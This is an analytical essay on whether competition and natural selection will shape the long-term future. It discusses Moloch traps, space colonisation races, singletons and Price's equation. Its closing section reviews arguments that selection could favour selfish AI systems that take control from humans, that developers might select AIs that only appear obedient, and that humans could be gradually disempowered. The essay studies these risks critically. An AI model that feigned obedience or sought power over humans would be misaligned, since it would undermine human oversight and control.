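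Height avoids some of these problems. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to earlier foragers, people from the first farming period were about 3.8 centimetres shorter than expected. But when the researchers also adjusted for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres and was no longer statistically significant. This is some evidence of worse childhood health, but not conclusive evidence.

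A less healthy way of life could spread if it led people to raise more children. Abigail Page and colleagues (2016) found this pattern among the Agta, present-day foragers in the Philippines, some of whom have settled down and begun to farm. The more settled Agta had more infections and lost more of their children, but had so many more births that they still raised more children to adulthood. The Agta are an imperfect model for the Stone Age because they have long traded with farming neighbours, but their case shows that a population can grow while its health worsens.

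The claim that almost nobody would have chosen farming is harder to establish. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi concedes that there are no memoirs by reluctant farmers and offers his account only as a plausible big picture. Foragers also lost many children, and some may have liked having a permanent house and a full granary. The first people to plant crops presumably chose to do so, one season at a time. Assadi's argument best fits the later outcome, because those people did not choose a continent full of farmers who could no longer go back to foraging.

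### Moloch and the cosmic commons

In the essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander lists farming among what he calls multipolar traps. The essay takes Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Alexander argues that a system can continue even if everyone in it hates it and nobody is working to keep it going, because each person is only responding sensibly to what the others do.

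His clearest example works like the ten-society game, but with more players. A thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone installs one, each farm makes $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he makes $999 and the others make $699. His neighbours have the same reason to switch theirs off, and eventually every farm earns nothing again.

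Alexander generalises from such cases that when people compete for one thing, someone eventually finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. The others must copy the sacrifice or fall behind. Once all have copied it, nobody is ahead any more, and they have all lost something they valued.

Alexander also explains why the world isn't already much worse. Sometimes resources are so plentiful that competitors can be wasteful and still survive. Competition also has physical limits, since a slave owner who allowed his slaves no sleep would soon get no work out of them. Companies need customers and politicians need votes, so they have to give people some of what they want. People can also coordinate. Alexander fears that technology will weaken these restraints, for instance by making human workers unnecessary. He considers an authoritarian state that suppresses competition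 at home, but thinks foreign rivals would outcompete it. He hopes instead for a "Gardener", a power strong enough to protect human values everywhere.

The essay is persuasive about how such traps work but less so about how common they are. Competition is rarely so tight that a firm or a state must make every possible sacrifice to survive. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander assumes complete selfishness and that people who were only 95 per cent selfish would do better. Suppose each society in the ten-society game counts the others' losses at 5 per cent of its own. Adopting still gains it 2, while the harm to the other nine counts for 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, so it adopts. With fifty societies and the same harm to each, the harm counts for 49 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the society refrains. A little altruism can therefore matter a great deal when the harm reaches many others, but much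 less in a contest among a few great powers.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a different criticism in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He thinks Alexander does not adequately distinguish between traps that every party would like to escape and contests in which some parties' values give them an inherent advantage. Coordination can solve the traps because nobody wants the bad outcome.

Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) describes a trap that could catch colonists spreading from star to star. Because nothing travels faster than light, no authority at home could overtake the leading ships and make them stop. At each star the colonists would decide how long to stay, how many ships to send onward and how fast to send them. The frontier would fill with the descendants of whoever had moved on most quickly, even if most colonists had wanted to stay and build something. In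 Carlsmith's account, each party burns vast resources to get ahead, although all would prefer to go slower.

If two groups race from the same place to the same stars and one is 1 per cent faster, the faster group reaches every star first. But if they agree to take opposite directions and respect each other's claims, the slower group reaches only about 3 per cent less space by any given date. Much of the waste therefore comes from the rule that whoever arrives first keeps the territory. The waste also depends on how much speed the extra fuel adds, which is little for a ship already close to the speed of light.

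### Why competition might become harsh again

Most people today live far above subsistence, and Assadi admits that much of modern life doesn't look like a harsh contest. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks this makes them less competitive. People can make such choices because economies have grown faster than populations for about two centuries.

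He doubts that this can last. Technology probably can't improve forever, because cooling a room or growing a meal takes some minimum amount of energy. If populations kept growing after economies stopped growing, incomes would fall back towards subsistence, and a society with nothing to spare would be less free to do anything that put it at a disadvantage.

The weak point is population growth, since birth rates have fallen as people have become richer. Bostrom replies in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that groups with many children will make up a growing share of the population. His example is the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, whose women averaged nine children. But their numbers also depend on how many of those children stay in the community. Assadi recommends a paper by Kevin Kuruc and others that disputes whether passing high fertility from parents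 to children is enough to keep a population growing.

Bostrom's other argument is more speculative. If human minds could run on computers, they could copy themselves almost instantly. A population that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year, and no economy could keep up. This would suddenly bring back a subsistence economy, but only if such minds are possible and nobody limits the copying.

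### Three ways out

Assadi thinks any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future, though none is guaranteed to: a world government, strong coordination between many independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

**World government.** A world government would have a monopoly on legitimate force, so it could ban a practice and punish anyone who adopted it. The long trend towards larger political units might end in a single world state if it continues. States might give up power gradually, as the American states did when they replaced the weak Articles of Confederation with the federal constitution. One country might also conquer the rest after a burst of growth. By Assadi's figures, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent during the Industrial Revolution. A country that began such a burst at 15 per cent, roughly the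 share he gives for the United States and for China today, might end up with nearly all of the world's output.

On the other hand, no government has ever ruled the whole world. Nuclear weapons also make conquest very dangerous, even for a much richer state. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would. A world government would also have to last, and even a million years is only a tiny fraction of the time that the Earth can still support life.

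**Strong multilateral coordination.** In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a state manages it or divides it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had preserved shared resources without either. In Alanya, in southern Turkey, fishers in the 1970s limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places, far enough apart that one boat's nets didn't interfere with the next. Each fisher drew lots for a starting place and moved one place along each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The system needed no police because anyone who took the wrong place would meet the fisher whose turn it was.

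Ostrom rated the Alanya system as fragile, although she also described shared pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan that had lasted for centuries. At Bodrum, on the Aegean coast, fishers failed to agree on limits after large trawlers and other newcomers joined them. Local agreements seem to work best when the members are few, know each other and can easily see who is cheating, and none of these conditions would hold in a race between competitors at distant stars.

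States have no police above them either, but they have almost eliminated chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited production and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Richer countries later helped poorer ones pay for the switch, and every member of the United Nations joined. This was an unusually easy case, because few companies made CFCs and substitutes were available, so a country that gave them up lost little competitive strength. Even so, scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The episode shows that monitoring can work, but that a violation can go on for years before anyone finds it.

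Agreements about military power are much harder. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why states fight wars when both sides would save lives and money by agreeing on the likely result beforehand. One reason is that states can't safely share what they know. A country that proved how strong its nuclear forces were might also reveal where to find them. Another is that states can't bind themselves to an agreement. If two countries agree that the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning, they could divide the disputed land 60 to 40 without fighting. But the stronger country would then be even stronger, and nothing would stop it from asking for more.

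New technology might help with both problems. Countries could deposit money that they would forfeit if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce one. Assadi is cautious about such machines because of a programming contest held in 2015. Entrants had to write software for verifying that an object was a nuclear warhead, so that inspectors could confirm its dismantling. The code had to look legitimate to expert judges but secretly accept fakes, and the winner managed it. Assadi sees no good reason to be confident that future technology will favour transparency over deception.

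Coordination would also be easier if people wanted the same things. Some political disagreements come from different beliefs about facts, and better evidence could resolve those. Moral views may converge too. Greater wealth might also help, because a second billion dollars is worth much less to its owner than the first and may not be worth risking death for. But the effect of wealth depends on how people now value money, and competition could change that.

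A strong defensive advantage would let every society protect itself easily, keep its own way of life and ignore what the others did. The foragers of the Andaman Islands survived for thousands of years partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies until none can ever reach another. People with good values could compete hard until they were safe, and only then use what they had won.

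Such protection can end. The British set up a penal colony on the Andaman Islands in 1858, and disease later killed most of the Great Andamanese. Nobody knows whether defence will have the advantage in space. A defender might see attackers coming from far away, but a small, fast object could come from any direction and do terrible damage to a planet. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence would have the advantage at about 80 per cent, but Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident. Defence also does nothing to stop a race for unclaimed territory, unless being unusually greedy gets a competitor little extra.

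### How likely is an evolutionary future?

If an evolutionary future is certain in the absence of all three conditions, the chance of one is at least the chance that all three will be absent. Assadi writes this as a product:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He doesn't supply numbers, but with invented inputs of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the lower bound is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.25. These inputs are conditional on humanity surviving and staying in control long enough for the question to matter. If there is a 20 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct or uncontrolled AI systems seize power first, the bound falls to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.

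The later inputs have to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ways out have failed. If states never form a world government because they distrust each other, they will probably also struggle to coordinate without one. Raising the middle input from 0.6 to 0.8 for this reason raises the bound, before the extinction adjustment, to about 34 per cent. Someone who gives each way out an 80 per cent chance, even when the earlier ones have failed, gets 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1 per cent. So a person can think an evolutionary future very unlikely without being nearly certain of any single way out, though they have to be optimistic about all three.

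### Is it really unavoidable without all three?

Assadi says in his paper's abstract that it is difficult to see how anyone could prevent an evolutionary future if all three conditions were missing. Later in the paper he makes the stronger claim that one would be impossible to avoid, and in his Hear This Idea interview he agrees that we should surely expect one. The stronger claim goes too far, for several reasons.

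Competition may be too weak to change much. Assadi concedes that obsessive colonists might not get much more of space than colonists with other goals. If so, people could compete freely for a very long time and still want much the same things at the end. Chance or early accidents might then affect the outcome more than competition does. Nobody would have chosen the resulting future, but it would not be an evolutionary one, because competition would not have produced it.

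Competition might also lead somewhere that people would have chosen anyway. Assadi's definition requires the world to develop in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and a lack of control doesn't guarantee that. In the interview, he says his main concern is whether anyone gets to choose. On that reading, his claim is much closer to being true by definition, but also less worrying, since an unchosen future could be a good one.

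Partial solutions can also work. Four societies out of ten can gain by restraining themselves as long as the others don't conquer them. A group of states might protect a few things it cares about most, even if the rest of the world doesn't. Assadi could reply that this just combines weaker forms of coordination and defence. But if those two categories include every arrangement that works, saying that one of them is necessary is no longer informative.

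If the chance of an evolutionary future when none of the three conditions is met is 50 per cent instead of 100, the bound falls from 25 per cent to about 13, which is still far too high to ignore. These objections defeat Assadi's stronger claim, but not his conclusion that ruling out such a future would be a serious mistake.

### The case for a singleton

Bostrom argues for a more demanding remedy. He is concerned with "eudaemonic" agents, which are conscious and do some things for their own sake, such as making music or spending time with friends. He asks what could protect them if agents that cared only about spreading were more efficient. He thinks we have no strong reason to rule this out, though he doesn't claim it will happen.

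Bostrom concludes that preventing the dangerous agents from arising can only be a minor part of the answer. Advanced copying methods could remove nearly all random errors, but learning and new combinations of abilities could still change what agents want. Some people alive today would also gladly give up leisure to spread copies of themselves.

The alternative is to change what succeeds, which a government could do by taxing the most ruthless ways of working and subsidising the lives it wanted to protect. Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market would not protect these lives by itself. The more efficient agents might steal from the others or capture their governments. The protected agents' values, or their children's, might change. And even if a million people wanted such lives to continue, each might leave it to the others to pay.

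He then argues that no local government could keep up this policy for long. A government that taxed efficiency would fall behind rivals that didn't, so the same selection would operate between governments instead of between individuals. A government that foresaw this might abandon its policy before anyone attacked it. Only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, would have no outside rivals to fall behind.

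Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a permanent alliance of leading powers and even a moral code that everyone enforces. He also considers a long war between shifting alliances, in which some eudaemonic agents might bargain their way onto the winning side. If the members of the winning alliance could bind themselves permanently, the survivors would be safe, but the alliance would itself be a singleton, and war would be a wasteful and dangerous way to create one.

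This breadth makes his conclusion easier to accept, since a treaty that reliably stopped one dangerous race might achieve much of what he has in mind. It also makes the argument less informative about what anyone should build. The argument depends on the protected way of life being a competitive disadvantage. If that disadvantage is very small, or if defence is strong, a local government could protect that way of life without help.

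### The dangers of central control

A power able to stop a harmful race could also suppress resistance to its own rule. Bostrom warns that a singleton might be a global and permanent oppressive regime. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks a worldwide totalitarian state might be unusually stable. Its people would have no freer or richer neighbours to show them that life could be better, and its rulers could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone.

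Carlsmith also lists less dramatic dangers of central control. It could lead to incompetence and a uniform culture, and it could end experiment and discovery. A world authority might behave like a guild or a monopoly, doing its job badly while keeping out anyone who could do it better. He points out that people who favour more control tend to picture the version they like best, and they may get a different one.

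Such control also might not work. The authority would have to foresee which practices were dangerous and prevent internal rivalries, without stopping people from learning or changing their minds. People would still compete for the top jobs even if the authority had no outside competitors. A dictator needs the support of generals and officials, and the people best at winning that support might not be the ones who care most about human values.

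How much risk is worth taking depends largely on how bad the alternative is. Suppose that a good singleton is worth 100, a tyranny −50 and a world of uncontrolled competition 40. Building a singleton is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 60 per cent chance of being good. If uncontrolled competition is worth only 10, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. Nobody knows the real values, and Assadi notes that futurists disagree about how good or bad life in an evolutionary future would be.

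Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require constraining competition a good deal, despite the risks of doing so. He is fairly optimistic that ordinary coordination will be enough to stop races that every party would like to end. Assadi also thinks that promoting coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government. In Hanson's race, for example, the colonists would mainly need to agree on who owns which stars before the first ships leave. They would also need a way to enforce those claims once the ships were out of reach.

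## Whether competition selects against good values

An agreement can end a race that every party would like to end. Agreements are much less useful when some competitors do better because of what they value, since those competitors don't want to stop. Kindness, honesty and leisure may all be disadvantages in competition, and agents who do without them might gradually replace those who don't. But values can also spread by persuasion, so a group's values can become more common even as the group falls behind in numbers or wealth.

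### Growth against persuasion

In 1970 George Price, an American chemist who had taught himself evolutionary theory, published an equation that separates these effects. It splits the change in the average of any trait into two terms:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here *z* is how much of the trait a member of the population has, *w* is the number of successors that member leaves, and w̄ is the average of *w*. Δz is the average *z* of a member's successors minus the member's own, and E means the average over all members. The first term, selection, is negative if members with more of the trait leave fewer successors. The second, transmission, covers any change in the trait between members and their successors, including changes of mind.

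Suppose 1,000 people live in societies that care for the weak and 1,000 live in societies that don't. Caring uses resources, so the caring societies leave 5 per cent fewer successors each generation. If the other societies leave 1,000 successors, the caring ones leave 950, and their share of the population falls from 50 per cent to 48.7 per cent. If nothing else changed, that share would take about 43 generations, or roughly 1,100 years, to fall to 10 per cent.

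If the caring societies persuade 25 of the other 1,000 people in each generation, both sides have 975 and the caring share returns to 50 per cent. In Price's equation, with *z* = 1 for people in caring societies and 0 for everyone else, the selection term is (0.475 − 0.975 × 0.5) / 0.975 = −0.0128, and the transmission term is 0.5 × 0.025 / 0.975 = +0.0128. A persuasion rate of 2.5 per cent therefore offsets a growth disadvantage of 5 per cent.

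The rate required depends on how common caring already is:

| Share of people in caring societies | Share of the others they must persuade per generation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 4.5% |

The required persuasion rate is 5 per cent times the caring share. A small caring minority needs only a low rate because it has few losses to make up and many people to recruit from. If the caring societies always persuade 2 per cent of the others, however many of them there are, their share settles at 40 per cent. But a minority also has fewer persuaders, so the persuasion rate may rise in proportion to the caring share. In that case, the caring societies eventually take over if the rate would exceed 5 per cent when nearly everyone is caring, and disappear if it would be lower.

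Persuasion can also draw people away from caring societies. If 1 per cent of their members leave in each generation, the break-even rate at an even split rises from 2.5 to about 3.5 per cent.

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade shows that values can spread even when acting on them is expensive. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost Britain almost 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. Britain used treaties, payments and naval force as well as argument, so its influence depended partly on wealth and power that a less competitive country would have lacked.

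Selection between groups can also favour caring even when selection within each group works against it. Suppose one village of 100 people has 80 helpers and another has 20. Each person leaves one successor plus half the village's share of helpers, which makes 1.4 in the first village and 1.1 in the second, but helpers leave 0.05 fewer. The first village grows to 136 people, 108 of them helpers, and the second to 109, 21 of them helpers. The share of helpers falls slightly in each village but rises overall from 50 to about 53 per cent. If the villages never mix or split, though, the decline within each one eventually lowers the overall share too.

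Price's equation is true by definition, so it can't be used to determine whether caring is a disadvantage or how persuasive it is. But it does imply that a pessimist has to show that good values are a large enough disadvantage, for long enough, to outweigh whatever they gain through persuasion.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom thinks our past is only weak evidence that evolution tends to go well. Even if life went extinct on 99.9 per cent of planets before anyone evolved who could think about it, the thinkers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken record of success. And even a reliable past trend could end when conditions change.

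He describes two ways in which it could end without any decline in intelligence or complexity. The first, which he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, goes like this:

1. People learn to scan a brain and run it as software, and some of these "uploads" make many copies of themselves.
2. Engineers learn to separate mental abilities into modules and to connect modules taken from different minds.
3. Modules that follow a common standard work with more partners and earn more, so standard modules spread.
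4. Uploads stop doing their own arithmetic and hire a module for it. Later they hire modules to put their thoughts into words, and finally to make their personal decisions.
5. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, like people who insist on growing their own vegetables, and they lose ground.
6. Eventually the economy consists of very complex arrangements of modules, none of which is conscious.

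Bostrom objects to this world because nobody is left to benefit from the wealth, not because machines have replaced biological humans. He compares the arrangements of modules to companies and states, which can be more complex than any person, though most people don't believe that they feel anything themselves.

The scenario needs at least three conditions besides uploading. First, abilities must be separable without much loss, but a mathematics module might only work well with the language module that developed beside it. Second, the most efficient combination of abilities must be unlike a human mind. Companies keep some work in-house because finding and supervising contractors takes time and money, and minds might stay whole for similar reasons. Third, the winning arrangements must lack consciousness. This condition is the least certain, since nobody knows which systems are conscious, and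 a system's efficiency doesn't imply that it lacks consciousness.

In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers may be conscious but have no time for friendship, music, sport or jokes. Bostrom imagines them working without a break at some dull task that improves an economic statistic in the eighth decimal place. This would happen only if enjoyable activities were a competitive disadvantage and competition were intense enough to eliminate even small disadvantages. Leisure that made people work better would survive, but only as much of it as raised their total output.

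Neither condition clearly holds today. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks constantly, yet hardly anyone does. Our desires evolved in conditions that no longer exist and haven't adapted to present ones, a mismatch he thinks may be temporary.

One reason for hope is that people danced and told stories long before modern wealth, when competition was much harsher. Biologists often explain extravagant behaviour as a signal that is hard to fake, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Future agents might keep music and humour for the same reason. Bostrom has three doubts. Many such displays serve to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce by copying themselves, without mates. An auditor who inspected an agent directly might provide the same information more efficiently, just as a bank learns more from a borrower's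 accounts than from an expensive watch. And some signals aren't worth preserving, such as displays of bravado that lead to gang violence.

The agents that Bostrom wants to protect could lose by dying out, or by keeping their numbers while others grow around them. He regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because the others would use up resources that could have supported better lives. But he accepts that unconscious agents could be useful. If they tripled total resources while reducing the protected agents' share from 100 to 40 per cent, the protected agents would have 20 per cent more than before. Price's equation would still show a large decline, because it tracks averages and not amounts.

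### Rivals who do not want to stop

A fish farmer who liked filthy water would have no reason to sign an agreement to run the filters. Carlsmith thinks such rivals are a harder problem than competitive traps because they are already getting what they want.

His main example is a "locust-like" value system, which treats growing and consuming resources as fast as possible as an end in itself. Suppose colonists could reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster by burning the entire galaxy they were in. Colonists who wanted to fill that galaxy with happy people would rather preserve it, and so would a machine that wanted to fill it with paperclips, so the two could agree to slow down. Colonists with locust-like values would refuse, because they would want to burn the galaxy anyway.

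Even locusts might accept some bargains, depending on what they value. If they care about the total amount they consume, they have a reason to avoid a war that destroys resources they haven't yet reached. Coordination fails completely only if they value speed or fighting for its own sake.

Locusts would violate an assumption that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, named in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). In the board game Hex, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Christiano applies a similar idea to influence over the future. Suppose a hostile AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control 99 per cent. The humans could form 99 groups, each as strong as the AI, and copy whatever it did to gain influence. By symmetry, each of the hundred competitors should expect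 1 per cent of the influence over the future, so humans should end up with 99 per cent.

Christiano treats this as a useful starting point rather than a theorem, and most of his essay is about how it could fail. He considers the most important failure to be that people might be unable to make AI systems pursue human goals. Several others would apply to any competitors. A group with 1 per cent of the resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it got half, and people who care about the world couldn't credibly make the same threat. Competitors might also save at different rates. Suppose humans had 99 units of resources and an AI had 1. If humans spent nine-tenths of theirs on enjoying the present and the AI invested everything, humans would invest 9.9 units and the AI 1, so the AI could expect about 9 per cent of the future instead of 1 per cent. Christiano thinks a majority might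 recover some of that loss, for example by taxing savers.

Carlsmith adds other disadvantages for good agents. They may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective strategy may involve tyranny or suffering, which they would consider bad even if they won. They may have to protect fragile human bodies. They may also devote a lot of resources to making sure that their descendants share their values, which a rival doesn't need to do if it doesn't care what its descendants want. People may be easier to persuade of some values than others. And an agent that never considers whether its methods are acceptable may move faster than one that does, even if those methods would horrify it on reflection.

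Many bad agents would share these handicaps. A dynasty that wants to rule forever also has to protect bodies and indoctrinate heirs. Carlsmith admits that he can imagine whichever rival would beat good values, and that real competition may never produce it. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale of strength, since a shark beats a gorilla in the sea but loses to it on land. Still, he expects steady pressure towards locust-like values, because agents who start to want power for its own sake may gain an advantage over those who want it only as a means.

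Carlsmith separates this problem from the fate of human workers. When a parent hires a guard to protect a child, the guard does the work but serves the parent's values. Similarly, people could in principle own machines that did all the work and competed on their behalf, so human values could do well even if human labour were worthless. The question is whether machines working for good values would still lose to equally capable machines working for something else.

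### Competing first and spending later

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, argued in 2012 that competition need not select against good values. He imagined two civilisations that begin to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to create rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as possible by waiting to create happy lives until they have claimed the most distant galaxies within reach.

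The ships would have to carry instructions to eventually do this. Shulman guessed that these might add a billionth to the data on board and slow the ships by a trillionth. Over a journey of 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, far less than the typical distance between stars. Any handicap would eventually matter in an endless universe, but the expansion of space limits how many galaxies the ships can reach, so the race ends before such a small difference can add up.

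A handicap of 5 per cent per generation for caring societies would halve the ratio of caring people to others in about 14 generations, while a handicap of one part in a trillion would take about 700 billion generations to do the same. So much of the disagreement about locusts is about how large the handicap is and how long it lasts.

The Eudaimonians might still have to burn some galaxies for speed to keep up. Shulman answered that burning helps most early in the race, when a little extra speed leads to many further colonies, and is pointless for the last galaxies. If colonists had to burn every galaxy within half the distance they could reach, and galaxies were evenly spaced, they would lose only an eighth of the galaxies within reach.

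This argument depends on settled territory being easy to defend, because otherwise the Eudaimonians could never safely stop competing. It also depends on their purpose surviving an extremely long delay. Robin Hanson agreed that patient colonists could keep much of what they claimed, but stressed how much foresight and self-control this would take. Shulman replied in effect that machines can have both, and that error-correcting codes can make their copying far more reliable than biological reproduction.

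Perfect copying wouldn't be enough if agents changed as they learned. Bostrom suggests a partial remedy he calls a safety pact. Before making a major change to its own mind, an agent could give a trusted friend, or a copy of itself, the power to reverse the change if it turned out badly. The overseer would need to stay unchanged long enough to judge, which could be a handicap.

Christiano argued more generally in 2013 that evolution does not favour selfishness as such. Anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. He offered two reasons why selfishness has nevertheless done well so far. The first is that animals, including humans, rarely plan far ahead, so those that happened to want food and offspring beat those that wanted anything else. The second is that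 nobody can pass on their values reliably. Children form their own opinions, and a charitable foundation has to hire new staff, who gradually pull it back towards everyone else's values.

If future agents could plan far ahead and copy their values accurately, both reasons would disappear. Christiano thought selection would then favour patience. Suppose two investors each earn 5 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends enough that her wealth grows by only 2 per cent. If they start with equal fortunes, the patient investor has about 95 per cent of their combined wealth after a century. Christiano expected patient agents to gain a growing share of influence in general in the same way. He also believed that people's preferences about the very distant future are mostly altruistic, so he expected altruism to become more common.

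### Who would be patient?

One early reader of Christiano's essay objected that agents with stable values might be too inefficient to survive until these advantages appeared. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Brian Tomasik (2013) accepted that some far-sighted altruists could keep up with their rivals, so altruism might never vanish completely. But he couldn't see how caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace large companies and governments, which also plan strategically. Rich egoists can invest in the most important new technologies just as altruists can, and an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to be patient as an altruist.

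The optimistic conclusion has a serious problem if selection doesn't depend on what patient agents value, because the mixture of values among them would then stay the same. If a tenth of them were altruists at the start, a tenth would still be altruists after a long period of neutral competition. That would be far better than none, but the world wouldn't be mainly devoted to the good of others. Tomasik guesses that the future balance between egoism and altruism will roughly resemble the balance among powerful people today, partly because he distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change.

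He also expects reciprocity to persist and perhaps increase, because powerful agents often gain by cooperating with each other. Compassion for animals and others who can't repay it doesn't bring that advantage. He thinks much of today's altruism is a by-product of emotions that evolved for other purposes, and that renewed competition might remove it.

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Neil Crawford (2024) divided Christiano's case into three premises: that people who care most about the distant future will have more influence over it, that their values are mostly close to Christiano's own, and that they will succeed in making the future good. Crawford argued against all three.

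Crawford tests the second premise with the replicator equation, a standard model in which a group's share grows when it spreads faster than the average:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which it spreads, and f̄ is the average rate. Suppose altruists who care about the distant future make up 1 per cent of people and spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. The altruists' share reaches about 10 per cent after five time steps and 60 per cent after ten, which is roughly what Christiano would hope for.

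Crawford then adds a group of fanatics, who also care intensely about the distant future but want something terrible. They start at 0.2 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists still spread faster than most of the population, but more slowly than the fanatics. Their share peaks at just over 20 per cent after about eight steps, then falls to about 1 per cent by step 20, when the fanatics make up nearly all the rest.

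The rates are invented, and Crawford doesn't expect any group to keep the same rate forever. In another run of the model, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and otherwise spread at 0.8. The altruists start with 5 per cent and spread at a steady 1.5. They overtake all ten groups, because each fanatical group averages only 0.92. So a movement that spreads explosively for a few years, as Nazism and Maoism did, may still lose in the long run. The model can produce either result, depending on the long-run rates, which nobody knows.

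Crawford's criticism of the first premise is less convincing. He argues that altruists may hesitate to act because they worry about making irreversible mistakes, while people with short-term aims can change the distant future without intending to. One of his examples is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement. That decision could have large effects for a long time, but it wouldn't make people in the distant future share Trump's values, and Christiano's claim was about whose preferences would prevail. Crawford's point that hesitation could let somebody else take control first is stronger.

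Crawford disputes the third premise by pointing out that even altruists with complete control might build AI systems that didn't share their aims, or might give those systems values the altruists would later reject. He concludes that we should be deeply uncertain whether the future will be good, which is a weaker claim than that it will be bad.

The pessimists' argument works only if good values put even a patient, strategic agent at a disadvantage, and if that disadvantage keeps accumulating faster than persuasion can make up for it. Christiano's argument requires faithful copying, protection from theft and threats, and a population of patient agents who are mostly altruistic to begin with. That last premise looks the weakest. Shulman's premises are easier to satisfy because his argument only requires good values to hold their share, not to increase it.

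### Selection among AI systems

Some writers have applied the same reasoning to AI. It matters most if many systems compete, rather than one dominating. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* calls the first future "AI polytheism" and the second "monotheism".

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection could give the most influential future AI agents selfish tendencies. He claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Altruism does evolve, mainly between relatives or between partners who can repay each other, but AI systems aren't our relatives and might come to need little from us. He also claims that competition between developers may weaken safety measures so much that selection largely decides which designs survive. These effects would reinforce each other,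 because selfish systems would be more likely to take control from humans, leaving fewer people able to restrain them. He accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent this.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks and two co-authors use "selfish" unusually broadly, for any trait that expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. A system that takes over a task and leaves people jobless counts as selfish even if it has no concept of humans. By that standard the power loom was selfish too, since it spread by replacing weavers, but the influence went to its owners. To conclude that machines that are selfish in this sense will compete with all of humanity, one must also show that their owners lose control of them.

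The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a related objection in *The Selfish Machine?* They accept that AI systems can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but compare the process to domestication. Wolves had to survive in the wild, whereas people decided which dogs would breed, and often chose the obedient ones. Even harsh selection can favour docility if the people in charge want it. In a Siberian experiment that began in 1959, Dmitri Belyaev and his colleagues bred only the tamest of their farmed silver foxes. Within a few decades, many of the foxes sought human company much as dogs do.

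However, the results of domestication depend on what breeders select for. People bred pugs for flat faces and produced dogs that struggle to breathe. AI developers who select for time spent on an app may similarly get what Hendrycks and his co-authors call "survival of the most addictive". Developers can also select only for traits they can observe, so they might select a system that only appears obedient. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would pose a grave danger if they became feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision. They therefore disagree with Hendrycks mainly about how likely people are to keep control of the selection.

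*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose that control through steps that each looked reasonable to whoever took them, even if no AI system were selfish or tried to seize power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If machines could do the work and generate the tax revenue, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens. Companies that kept humans in important roles would fall behind those that didn't. The winners could then use their wealth to influence laws and culture, which would make the change harder to reverse.

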